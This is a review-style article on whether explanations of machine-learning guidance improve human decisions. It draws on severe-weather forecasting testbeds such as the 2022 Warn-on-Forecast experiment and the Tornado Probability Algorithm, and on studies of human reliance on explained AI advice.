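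A study of explanations faces the same problem. If the guidance were "no tornado" for each of Finley's cases, *q* would be 0.982, so almost anything that made forecasters accept it more often would raise their accuracy. Forecasters who accepted it every time would score 98.2% and miss every tornado. Using the Brier score does not solve this. A forecast of 0% for all 2,803 cases has an average score of 0.018, which looks excellent compared with the hail scores above.

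Researchers therefore have to report missed events and false alarms separately, and split *b* the same way. A forecaster who accepts a wrong "no tornado" leaves people without a warning, while one who accepts a wrong "tornado" sends them to shelter unnecessarily. An explanation could reduce one error and increase the other.

### What participants need to know

Even a careful count of outcomes can be a poor measure of whether a decision was good. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 40% may have decided well even if the day stays dry, depending on how much worse it is to get wet than to carry an umbrella unnecessarily. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain and 50 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day. With those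 penalties, taking the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. A participant who doesn't know the penalties can only guess that threshold.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that an experiment can show that people decide badly only if it gives them enough information to work out, in principle, what the best decision was. Participants must know their options, the possible outcomes, how the researchers will score their decisions, and how the information on the screen relates to the outcomes. An earlier version of the paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Thirty-nine drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten of those had given participants enough information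 to justify those conclusions.

In one of their invented examples, which is close to the question here, 500 people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Some also see how each feature of the flight contributed to the prediction. These people follow wrong advice more often, and the researchers in the example conclude that explanations promote overreliance. But nobody had told the participants how often flights were late, and they could not work out the chance of a delay from the AI's confidence figure alone, so even a perfectly rational participant could not have known when to follow the AI.

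Forecasters in a storm experiment would need to know roughly how many of the test storms produced tornadoes, how well the guidance had performed on similar storms, and how the researchers would weigh a miss against a false alarm. Their expectations would come from work in their own offices and would be wrong for a test set in which tornadoes were unusually common.

This criticism applies mainly to claims that people are biased. If researchers assign explanations at random, a difference in scores between the groups is still an effect of the explanations, even when the task is poorly specified. But the difference is harder to detect and interpret when participants guess at different goals.

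### Where an explanation could help

Hullman and colleagues also distinguish between reasons for a poor decision. People may start with a wrong idea of how common the event is, misread the display, give the new information the wrong weight, or choose a poor action given what they believe. At best, a saliency explanation could help forecasters read the guidance and decide how much weight to give it. It does not show how common tornadoes are or the consequences of missing one.

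Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish accepting too many or too few recommendations from accepting the wrong ones. They compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same share of recommendations but chooses them as well as possible. The forecaster in the earlier example, who scored 72%, accepted 76 of 100 recommendations. An ideal decision-maker who accepted 76 would get 96 cases right. So 24 of the forecaster's 28 errors come from accepting the wrong recommendations, and the other four come from accepting too few.

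Guo and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. Participants accepted the AI's answers somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance much less than accepting answers to the wrong questions. The researchers suggest that explanations should show where an AI is likely to succeed or fail, not only how it reaches its answers. Forecasters who ask about failure modes want much the same information.

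Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and prediction, such as a saliency map, cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows exactly how they relate to outcomes. Forecasters lack that exact knowledge, so an explanation may still help them by drawing attention to something they overlooked. Expecting a benefit therefore means assuming that forecasters overlook something useful. Researchers can test this assumption before they build a display by collecting forecasters' decisions without explanations and calculating how much better those decisions could have been with full use of the same data. If the gap is small, no explanation of that data will help much.

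The 2025 paper with the umbrella example tested a related idea. In its online experiment, 421 people guessed house prices, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's estimate. Two features of the houses had been disguised so that participants could not interpret them, but one of the two AI models could use them. With that model's estimate alone, participants' average error fell by 5.96 percentage points. Adding an ordinary SHAP list made no real difference (5.88 points). When the list also highlighted the features through which the AI offered information that people lacked, error fell by 6.94 points.

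The gain is modest, and the researchers had designed the task to include the gap in knowledge. Still, the ordinary list ranks predictors by their effect on the model, which may not be what a forecaster needs to see. A forecaster who has already noticed a storm's low flash rate gains little from a list that puts flash rate first.

### A four-group experiment

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers could assign forecasters at random to four groups that work through the same storms:

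- no machine-learning guidance, only the usual radar, satellite and other data
- guidance alone
- guidance with a real saliency explanation
- guidance with a sham explanation, which looks equally convincing but does not reflect what the model computed for that storm.

Comparing guidance alone with no guidance shows whether the model helps. Comparing guidance plus the real explanation with guidance alone shows the total effect of adding the explanation. Comparing the real explanation with the sham separates the effect of its content from the effect of having any explanation. The sham is needed because random highlighting can also change decisions. In data that Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed, random highlighting raised people's accuracy at detecting fake hotel reviews by 7 points, and real heatmaps raised it by 10.

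If the real and sham explanations raise *a* and *b* by similar amounts, forecasters are responding to the appearance of an explanation. If only the real one lowers *b* without lowering *a*, its content is helping them catch errors. The real explanation might also lead to better decisions than the sham but no better than guidance alone, which would mean only that the sham did harm.

The sham explanation would have to be plausible, since meteorologists would quickly see through a heatmap that coloured random patches of clear air. Researchers might take the explanation from another storm of the same type and fit it to the storm on the screen. Because a sham could mislead someone, the experiment should use replayed storms rather than live warnings, and the researchers should tell forecasters about the sham afterwards. A testbed is the natural setting, and one in the United States hosted an experiment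 with explained guidance in 2022. The replay should present several storms at once to keep the pressure of a real shift. Researchers should also record when each warning goes out, since a correct warning that comes too late is of little use.

The test also needs many cases in which the model is wrong. By a standard sample-size calculation, each group must make about 350 decisions on wrong calls to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in *b* from 60% to 70%. With 20 forecasters in a group, each would have to judge nearly 90 storms if the model is wrong on one in five, or 35 if it is wrong on half. These figures are optimistic because they treat each forecaster's decisions as independent.

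Researchers who add errors should tell the forecasters, for the reasons Hullman and colleagues give. They can then put the measured *a* and *b* into the accuracy formula with the value of *q* from real operations. The result will be approximate, because people who often see a model fail may become less willing to accept its calls.

Forecasters carry what they learn from one storm to the next, so switching the same person between displays is risky. Someone who notices a sham explanation may distrust the real ones that follow. *Evaluating prediction based interventions* (2025) shows that people's responses to a predictive aid can create dependence between cases that makes the usual estimates of the aid's effect unreliable. Keeping each forecaster in one group limits the problem but requires more forecasters.

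Finally, forecasters have more time for explanations before the season than during a storm. Researchers could therefore give some of them real or sham explanations of past cases in training, then test all of them on new storms with the AI guidance but no explanations.

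## What happened when forecasters were given explained guidance?

No published trial appears to have given two groups of forecasters the same guidance, with an explanation for only one group, and then scored their decisions. The closest is an experiment that NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed ran online in May and June 2022. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that forecasters who had machine-learning guidance and clickable explanations issued better outlooks than forecasters who had neither. This is good evidence that the guidance and explanations together helped, but it can't show what the explanations contributed.

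### A randomised trial on live weather

Both groups used the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), an experimental ensemble of 18 physics-based forecasts that start from slightly different versions of the current atmosphere. It starts a new set of forecasts every half hour, extending up to six hours ahead, with grid points 3 km apart. The organisers moved the forecast area each day to a region where they expected severe storms.

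An ensemble like this shows the same storm in slightly different places and at different strengths. The forecaster has to turn that spread into a probability of hail, wind or tornadoes. The machine-learning guidance did this automatically. It merged the ensemble's predicted positions for a storm over 30 minutes into one track and summarised the storm and the surrounding air as a set of numbers. It used these numbers to estimate the chance that somebody would report a tornado, severe wind or severe hail within the track. Participants could see probabilities from a random forest and from a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers into a probability.

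Only the experimental group was supposed to use this guidance. Each group had two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other participants, many of them researchers or model developers who knew severe weather well. The organisers assigned people to groups at random, and each participant spent part of the week in each group, for example Monday to Wednesday in the control group and the last two days in the experimental group. The groups met in separate video calls and did not communicate with each other.

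Participants drew maps of the probability of tornadoes, wind of at least 50 knots and hail at least an inch across. They made one set for 4 to 5 pm Central time and another for 5 to 6 pm, with an hour to draw a first version and another hour to update it. Both groups forecast the same storms, so neither could benefit from easier weather. Using live weather also meant that nobody could recognise a famous case and remember how it ended.

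### What the explanation showed

Participants in the experimental group could click on a storm track to open a small chart. It listed five predictors for the chosen hazard and showed where the storm's value for each fell among the values for past storms with reports of that hazard. For example, a forecaster might see that the predicted rotation was stronger than in most past storms with tornado reports.

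For each hazard, the chart showed the same five predictors for every storm. Flora and colleagues had chosen them by combining several predictor-ranking methods and then applying their own knowledge of severe storms. The choice of predictors was a global explanation, because it reflected what mattered across the training data. The chart gave each predictor's value for the individual storm but did not show how far that value had raised or lowered the probability, so it was neither an attribution heatmap nor a list of contributions like the one SHAP produces.

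The earlier toy model, with a tornado probability of 0.2*r* + 0.6*rc*, illustrates the difference. For the storm with rotation *r* = 0.8 and instability *c* = 0.5, integrated gradients attributed 0.28 of the 0.40 probability to rotation. Without any instability, both the probability and rotation's contribution would fall to 0.16. A chart like the testbed's would show rotation at the same point in both cases, because the rotation has not changed.

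The chart was also the same for both kinds of model. If the random forest gave a storm a 50% chance of severe wind and the logistic regression gave it 20%, clicking on the storm would not help a forecaster understand why the two probabilities differed.

Comparing a storm only with past severe storms can also mislead. Suppose 80% of storms with tornado reports have wind shear above 40 knots, but so do 70% of storms without them. A storm with 45 knots of shear would look typical of tornadic storms, although its shear hardly distinguishes it from storms without tornado reports.

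A forecaster could still catch some errors with such a chart, without knowing anything about how the model worked. If the guidance gave a storm a high probability of severe wind, but all five values were far below those of past storms with severe wind, the forecaster would have good reason to look again.

### The scores

Flora and colleagues compared the updated outlooks with official storm reports, counting the hazard as having occurred at every point within 39 km of a report. One of their scores, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen place where the hazard occurred had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen place where it did not. A score of 0.5 means no skill, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

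This score includes correct forecasts for the many places where nothing happened, which was also the problem with Finley's percentage of correct tornado forecasts. The researchers therefore added the performance diagram. It plots the share of events that forecasters caught against the share of their alarms that were right, so correct forecasts of "nothing" don't count. A larger area under the curve means better performance.

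| Hazard | Area under the ROC curve, NWS forecasters with the guidance | Gain in area under the performance diagram over NWS forecasters without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe hail | 0.91 | 20–25% |
| Severe wind | 0.90 | 20–25% |
| Tornado | 0.83 | more than 50% |

The NWS forecasters with the guidance beat those without it on both measures for all three hazards. Their probabilities also matched the observed frequencies most closely, and they had the best Brier scores relative to a constant forecast of the average frequency.

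The tornado gain looks the largest but is the least certain, because the forecast hours produced only 70 tornado reports, compared with 815 wind reports. Flora and colleagues advise caution about the tornado figure, and in their summary they describe the improvement as greatest for wind and smallest for tornadoes.

The wind result has its own weakness, because winds below the severe threshold can still damage trees, which in forested areas can lead to reports of severe wind. Flora and colleagues suspect that machine-learning models may be good at predicting these near-severe winds. If so, the outlooks would agree better with the reports without being any better at predicting truly severe wind.

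The next day, participants rated the outlooks from poor to excellent, using storm reports, radar estimates of hail size and local offices' warnings. For all three hazards, they gave significantly higher ratings to outlooks from the NWS forecasters who had used the guidance. Some raters had helped draw the outlooks they were judging, but most ratings came from other people.

Participants from outside the NWS benefited too. Flora and colleagues averaged their maps into one consensus outlook per group. With the guidance, this consensus scored about as well as or better than the NWS forecasters who lacked it, even though the participants had used the guidance for at most two or three days. The researchers attribute the improvement to the explicit hazard probabilities, which participants could transfer to their own maps, and not to the explanations.

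### Northwest Ohio, 3 May 2022

The afternoon of 3 May shows how the guidance could change a forecast. The machine-learning guidance gave raised probabilities of severe wind in the southern Ohio River valley and northwest Ohio. In northwest Ohio, the ensemble's own wind forecast was weak and below the severe threshold. The NWS forecasters with the guidance still included that area in their outlooks, and that part of the forecast verified well. Those without the guidance badly underestimated the event. Across the two forecast hours, the group with the guidance gave a wind probability above 5% to an area nearly ten times as large as the group without it did.

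The guidance led forecasters to expand their outlooks on some days and focus them on others, so larger areas do not seem to be the only reason they caught more events. On 26 May, the control group's area was six times as large as the experimental group's, and one forecaster with the guidance drew a small, concentrated threat area that agreed well with the wind reports.

An explanation should be most useful in a case like Ohio, where the guidance disagreed with the physics-based forecasts it took as input. Either the guidance was wrong, or it reflected something missing from the raw wind forecast. A forecaster who opened the chart could have checked whether the Ohio storms resembled earlier storms with damaging wind. Flora and colleagues think surprises like this one probably led participants to check other WoFS products for context, but they did not record which products people opened. We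 therefore can't tell whether anyone clicked on the Ohio storms or whether the chart influenced the outlook.

They also don't describe an opposite case, in which the guidance highlighted an unexpected area and no severe weather followed. Such a case would be just as informative. The explanation would have looked much the same on the screen, and it could have either helped forecasters reject the guidance or led them to accept it.

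### Why the explanations can't take the credit

The control group had neither the guidance nor the explanations, and the experimental group had both, so the results can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the guidance. Suppose the gain for severe wind was 22%. If the guidance alone would have produced the same gain, the explanations made no difference. If it would have produced 15%, they helped, and if it would have produced 30%, they did harm, perhaps by taking up time. Distinguishing these cases would have required a third group with the guidance alone, as in the four-group design described earlier.

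Participants with the guidance also reported viewing significantly more WoFS products. They often viewed more than ten, while control participants often viewed ten or fewer. Flora and colleagues acknowledge that viewing more products may account for part of the better scores, although they cite an earlier WoFS study that found no significant relationship between the number of products viewed and forecast quality.

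Several other caveats from the researchers affect how far the result extends:

- Forecasters apply to take part in the testbed, and those who apply tend to be keen on new tools. They may have followed the guidance more readily than their colleagues would.
- Both groups used the same web page, and only an honour system kept the control group away from the guidance. Facilitators reminded them often. If some looked anyway, the true benefit of the guidance was probably larger than the measured one.
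- Participants could devote most of their attention to WoFS. Forecasters on a normal shift have other duties and may have less time for the guidance and its explanations.
- Some people in the experimental group may have trusted the guidance too much, especially those who did not know its errors and biases.

We can't settle the last of these points from average scores, because a group that only copied good guidance would still beat a group that had none. Flora and colleagues did not separate the outlooks by whether the guidance was right, or score the guidance itself for the same hours. Readers therefore can't calculate the acceptance rates *a* and *b*, or tell whether the forecasters improved on the guidance or just copied it.

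The researchers observe that when the NWS forecasters with the guidance performed poorly, those without it did too. Overreliance on the guidance would be hard to see in this comparison, so the pattern doesn't establish that the guidance rarely misled anyone. The guidance takes its storms from WoFS, the same ensemble the control group used. If the ensemble puts a storm in the wrong place, the machine-learning model will attach its probabilities to that wrong place, and both groups will tend to make the same mistake.

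### More products and no clear rise in confidence

Flora and colleagues expected the guidance and explanations to make forecasters more confident and reduce the number of products they consulted, but neither happened. Both groups were moderately confident on average. Forecasters in the experimental group more often described themselves as very or extremely confident about tornadoes and hail, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

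Yet when asked, most of the experimental group said the guidance had helped their confidence. The two results may be compatible, since a real effect could be too small to detect. But they show that people can report a boost from a tool without being measurably more confident than people who never had it. This matters because many testbed evaluations have only self-reports.

Many participants felt able to issue higher probabilities when the guidance matched their expectations, but their confidence fell when it didn't. The forecasters Cains and colleagues interviewed had likewise first checked new guidance against their conceptual models.

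Participants viewed more products, perhaps because they were checking the guidance before relying on it, as selective reliance requires, or perhaps because the guidance was just one more thing to look at. The number of products viewed is not enough to tell which. The researchers expect forecasters to need fewer products after more training, as they learn which ones are worth opening.

### What participants said about the explanations

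Flora and colleagues found that most participants in the experimental group rated the explanations at least somewhat useful for each hazard, though slightly less useful than the guidance itself. The participants' written comments were more mixed, and many felt the charts had neither raised nor lowered their confidence.

Many people had used the charts little or not at all, because the charts were unfamiliar and it was unclear how to use the information to change an outlook. Better graphics might not fix this. A forecaster who learns that a storm's rotation is stronger than in most past tornadic storms still has to decide whether to raise the tornado probability from 10% to 15%, and the chart includes no rule for doing so.

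Others said the charts had made them more confident in their forecasts, often because they better understood what went into the model. Participants made these comments before they knew whether their outlooks were right, so the comments are consistent both with the claim that explanations improve decisions and with the claim that they only increase acceptance of the guidance.

The third theme was information overload, as some participants found that the charts added to an already heavy load. Participants had about two hours to draw their maps. A warning forecaster may have only minutes to decide about one storm, and is unlikely to make much use of a chart that feels like too much even with two hours.

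The researchers also asked which predictors an explanation should show, using two example charts side by side. One had the same predictors for every storm, and the other had predictors chosen for the individual storm. The storm-specific chart was the most popular choice, followed by no preference. One participant wanted the fixed set when forecasting near the area of greatest wind risk, and storm-specific predictors in places that seldom see strong winds. Another suggested combining two or three of each in one chart.

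Local saliency methods such as SHAP provide storm-specific predictors, so the kind of explanation participants chose most often was the one that most resembled a saliency explanation. However, they chose it from a static picture and had not used it to make a forecast. Their reactions to the fixed chart may not apply to storm-specific predictors. A storm-specific list could be more relevant, but it would take longer to read because forecasters could no longer learn five predictors once and find them in the same place every time.

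### Four forecasters and a heatmap in Korea

Four forecasters from South Korea's national weather agency tried an attribution heatmap, but not while making forecasts. Kim and colleagues showed them three clickable mock-ups of a display for the team's rainfall model. The simplest showed only the model's predictions. Another added the project's three explanations: past performance for the current type of rainfall, an attribution heatmap and a map of the model's confidence. The last simplified the heatmap display and added weather maps of data the model had not used, so that forecasters could check their own reading of the situation.

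The forecasters used a five-point scale to rate whether each explanation was easy to understand, whether they would use it in practice and whether they could trust the prediction. They reported trusting the predictions more with either explained version than without explanation. The past-performance display and the confidence map both raised trust somewhat.

The heatmap did worse. Forecasters found it hard to understand and thought they were unlikely to use it in practice. They also thought they were unlikely to use the confidence map, even though forecasters consulted earlier in the project had asked for local confidence. Kim and colleagues attribute the low usefulness ratings to the effort the displays required, because forecasters often have to decide quickly. The forecasters also said that the displays would need to connect with their existing systems.

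Before the test, the developers compared several attribution methods by deleting the inputs that each one ranked highest and measuring how fast the model's performance fell. A steep fall suggests that the method has found inputs the model depends on. The developers chose integrated gradients because it did best, so poor fidelity is not an obvious reason for the heatmap's reception. Kim and colleagues conclude that developers should measure how complex an explanation is as well as how faithful it is.

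This test is often the only evidence available on whether meteorologists benefit from heatmaps, and it is very weak evidence. Four people is too few for a reliable average. The explained versions combined the heatmap with two other explanations, so the higher trust may have had nothing to do with the heatmap. Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations increased "decision utility", but no one scored any forecasts by the participants. The test also doesn't show whether the higher trust was deserved. At six hours ahead, the model's score for heavy rain was only 0.126 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and more trust in such predictions could easily make a forecaster's decisions worse.

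The test does suggest that trust ratings alone can mislead. The same few people reported more trust in the explained displays but little intention of using two of the three explanations. If the test had measured only trust, the heatmap display would have looked like a success.

### The Tornado Probability Algorithm

The other forecaster trials mostly tested guidance whose display happened to include some explanatory detail. In spring 2021, 18 forecasters evaluated the Tornado Probability Algorithm, a random forest that detects rotation in data from a single radar and estimates the probability of a tornado. *The 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed Experimental Warning Program Radar Convective Applications Experiment* (Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes three weeks of online sessions on live and replayed storms. Sixteen of the forecasters came from the National Weather Service and two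 from the US Air Force.

Moving the mouse over a detection opened a list of the model's predictors. Some had labels such as "low", "medium" or "extreme", based on values in past severe storms, and markers showed whether a value was changing. The list, which resembled the chart in the 2022 experiment, showed forecasters what the model had received and how unusual it was, but not how much each predictor had contributed to the tornado probability.

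Forecasters welcomed the list of the tool's inputs because it appeared only when they asked for it, but even though they had volunteered to study a new tool, they found the default version too long for a simulated warning shift. They wanted to start with a few common items and add more if necessary, and the developers shortened the default list for the third week.

All 18 forecasters said they would choose the algorithm over the older tornado-detection algorithm, and 94% agreed that it increased their confidence in warning situations. When asked after each case whether it had helped them warn earlier, they said yes 71% of the time. Several explained that when the algorithm supported their reasoning, they would not need to wait for another radar scan before issuing a warning.

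An earlier warning is valuable if a tornado follows, but otherwise it is a false alarm that waiting for another scan might have prevented. To know whether the time saved was worth the false alarms, researchers would need to count both outcomes with and without the algorithm. Sandmæl and colleagues say they designed the sessions to gather feedback and ideas for improvement, not as a controlled experiment with a comparison group.

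One forecaster learned to use the algorithm's probability during a replay of a line of storms. The forecaster missed a weak tornado and found out only when a report came in. The algorithm had given the circulation that produced it a high probability compared with others in the case. When a new circulation later reached the same range, 40–45%, the forecaster issued a warning 10 to 12 minutes before the next tornado. The forecaster said they would have waited for more evidence without the algorithm.

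The forecaster had learned what a probability of 40–45% meant in this kind of storm by seeing what happened after an earlier one. Nothing in the account suggests that the list of predictors played a part. A single success proves little, and a forecaster could just as easily learn the wrong lesson from one storm. But this case fits what American forecasters said in interviews, that they based their trust on repeated use and outcomes.

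Many forecasters also said they were more accepting of false alarms once they knew how and why the algorithm responded to bad data. Large hail and faulty processing of the radar's wind data can both create false signs of rotation, which tended to produce higher tornado probabilities than ordinary clutter did. Forecasters asked for training on these situations.

The predictor list alone might not reveal such an error. If bad data create false shear, the list will show strong shear, which looks like a sound reason to expect a tornado. The forecaster has to recognise from the radar image that the shear is false. As with ProbSevere and low lightning, the list would alert only forecasters who already knew the failure mode. "More accepting" of false alarms is also ambiguous. It could mean that forecasters learned to ignore the bad detections and keep the good ones, or only that the errors annoyed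 them less. The researchers did not score the forecasters' warnings, which could have shown which meaning was right.

### ProbSevere and LightningCast in the testbed

CIMSS, which develops ProbSevere, chose similar measures. It planned to judge the third version at the testbed by whether it increased forecasters' confidence and skilfully extended the lead time of their warnings (CIMSS, 2021). Its quick guide reports testbed feedback on the same two questions. Both concern the guidance as a whole, so even a comparison group without ProbSevere would not have isolated the effect of any explanation.

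In 2023, twenty-two forecasters working in simulated local offices used ProbSevere, LightningCast and three other products. *GOES-R and JPSS Proving Ground Demonstration at the Hazardous Weather Testbed* (Thiel, 2023) describes their feedback from surveys, group discussions and blog posts. Every forecaster had access to all five products, so there was no comparison group for their warnings.

One part of that evaluation came closer to recording decisions. After issuing a warning, forecasters could fill in a form about how they had used the experimental products. They recorded 96 warnings, and in 32 of them they mentioned a display of cloud-top winds called OCTANE as part of the decision. Researchers could use such a form to ask whether an explanation had changed a forecaster's mind, then check the warning against what the storm did. The answers would still depend on forecasters knowing what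 had influenced them.

But the forms added to forecasters' work. Some felt overloaded on active days, when they had to watch the products, issue warnings, report each one, write blog posts and talk to developers. Thiel suggests collecting the information through the warning software instead. Anyone who tests an explanation under time pressure will face the same problem, because asking forecasters about the display leaves them less time to use it.

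### Explanations that developers have made but not tested on decisions

Developers already produce saliency explanations for some of the guidance that forecasters use. In CIMSS's *The impact of satellite inputs in ProbSevere v3*, the ProbSevere team used SHAP to plot how different predictors affected the final prediction for one storm. As a further check, they set the satellite-measured growth rate of the storm's cloud to zero and ran the model again, and the probability fell to 14%. Forecasters in the article get the usual pop-up of probabilities and predictor values. A trial could add the SHAP contributions to that pop-up for half of the forecasters and leave everything else unchanged.

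*Can Ingredients-Based Forecasting Be Learned?* (2025) applies tree interpreter to two years of Colorado State University's severe-weather probability forecasts, splitting each probability into contributions from the weather variables behind it. It examines whether those contributions make physical sense. An accompanying conference abstract, *Making Sense of Random Forest-Based Severe Weather Forecasts Using Tree Interpreter*, mentions plans for forecaster displays. Neither describes an experiment on forecasters' decisions.

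More recent testbeds have concentrated on the quality of the guidance. LightningCast returned in 2024 and 2025, but neither the *GOES-R and JPSS Proving Ground Demonstration Proposal* (NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed, 2024) nor the *HWT PG 2025 Demonstration Plan* (NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed, 2025) lists an explanation display among the products for forecasters to try. Seventeen National Weather Service forecasters took part in the 2025 sessions, which were again online (final report, *GOES-R and JPSS Proving Ground Demonstration at the Hazardous Weather Testbed*, NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed, 2025).

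A separate experiment that spring had a much larger programme. *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2025* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 formal evaluations of models, analyses and outlooks. Participants were to compare several sets of machine-learning probabilities for severe weather, and to rate global machine-learning models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against physics-based ones. One evaluation covered WoFSCast, a machine-learning model that imitates the Warn-on-Forecast ensemble with a fraction of the computing power. None of the 25 was designed to test whether an explanation helped anyone use these models.

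The 2026 experiment also included ratings of machine-learning guidance. OpenSnow's *StormNet Ranks First, Outperforming Google and Other Models* (2026) reports that hundreds of forecasters rated severe-weather predictions for three to seven days ahead and ranked the company's own model first. OpenSnow has an interest in publicising that result. The ranking measures which model's forecasts people judged best, and forecasters can agree on that without knowing when to overrule that model.

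Experiments that vary the explanation while keeping the advice the same do exist, but their participants have mostly worked on other tasks.

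## Do people follow explained AI advice more, even when it is wrong?

People often follow AI advice more when it comes with an explanation, even if the advice is wrong, but not always. The best-known evidence is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which describes experiments with 1,626 people. Explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was right. Other experiments have produced similar results, no effect, or the opposite effect. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether people can use the explanation to check the answer.

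### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues wanted to correct a flaw in earlier research. Many studies had concluded that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people. In a nutrition study, for example, people scored 46% alone, the AI scored 75%, and people who received its advice with explanations scored 74%. When an AI is that far ahead, anything that makes people follow it will improve their scores, even a meaningless explanation.

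They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. In two tasks, participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The AI scored 84%, and people working alone in pilot studies had scored 87% on beers and 85% on books. The third task had 20 questions from the US law-school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

About 100 people did each task in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others saw the answer, the score and an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, according to LIME, a saliency method that alters parts of the input and measures how the output changes. No automatic method produced reasonable explanations for the law-school questions, so the researchers used a test-preparation book to write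 short arguments for the AI's answers.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence score did not significantly improve results in any of the three tasks. This comparison is useful for forecasting because ProbSevere already shows forecasters a probability, to which its developers would add an explanation.

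The results differed when the researchers separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. That means both acceptance rates, *a* and *b*, went up.

The AI was right on 42 beer reviews and wrong on only 8, so a rise of one percentage point in *a* is enough to offset a rise of about five points in *b*. If both rates rose and overall accuracy stayed the same, then *b* must have risen more than *a*, which means participants became less selective.

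Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanation did 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could see the AI failing on easy cases and begin to discount it. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book-review participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law-school questions.

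The paper's abstract claims that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's advice "regardless of its correctness", but this is true of only two of the three tasks. The evidence also comes from very few AI errors, since every participant in a task saw the same 8 wrong answers about reviews or the same 7 wrong answers to law-school questions. Bansal and colleagues tested whether the differences in overall accuracy were statistically significant, but did not test the differences between right and wrong answers.

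In one version of the review display, a researcher chose the most convincing phrases by hand. More participants called these explanations useful than said so of the automatic ones (53% against 38% for beer reviews), but participants were not significantly more accurate with them.

### A heatmap can work like a good reputation

People can hardly tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, so they have little to go on except how competent the AI seems. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked 80 online workers in each condition to label 20 reviews each as real or fake. The AI was right 87% of the time.

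| What participants saw with the review | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one real and one fake | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap shaded the ten words the model weighted most heavily but did not show whether each word counted towards "real" or "fake". It still improved accuracy almost as much as the statement about the AI's record did. Participants followed the AI about equally often in the two conditions (78.7% of the time with the heatmap).

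Lai and Tan showed another group a heatmap highlighting randomly chosen words, to test how much of this effect came from the heatmap's content. These participants followed the AI 73.4% of the time, less than with the real heatmap but still significantly more than with the AI's answer alone. Part of the effect therefore came from seeing a heatmap, regardless of which words it highlighted.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how often people with the real heatmap accepted right and wrong answers. Let *q* = 0.87 be the share of the AI's answers that were right, *a* the share of right answers people accepted, and *b* the share of wrong answers they accepted. The overall share they accepted is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* = 0.787, and their accuracy is *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) = 0.725. Adding the two equations gives *qa* = 0.691, so people accepted roughly 79% of the right answers and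 74% of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan found no statistically significant difference between these two rates for this group.

Other additions had a similar effect. Some participants read a false statement that the AI was only 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss. They still followed it more often than people who had no information about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that the AI was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

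In this task, persuasion helped people because the AI was more accurate than their guesses. They would have done even better by accepting every answer. Forecasters are rarely in that position because they have their own skill, and their office needs them most when the guidance fails.

### A visible formula and an odd apartment

An explanation can make errors harder to catch even if it does not raise acceptance in ordinary cases. This happened in three of the four experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, but only some also saw the model's formula.

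The formula is a global explanation, but its shorter version was simple enough for anyone to work out what each feature contributed. It added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, then adjusted the total by a constant, so it overpriced apartments with too many bathrooms. To test whether people would notice, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms contributed $1.05 million to its predicted price, more than the floor area did.

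In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the formula corrected the inflated price less than people who saw only the prediction, even though seeing the formula should have helped them. The same thing happened when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down by a factor of ten, so unfamiliarity with New York prices does not explain the result. In a milder case, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction.

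On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-feature model. In the first experiment they reported more confidence in its predictions, but their estimates did not reflect it. Testing only ordinary apartments would have made the formula seem harmless.

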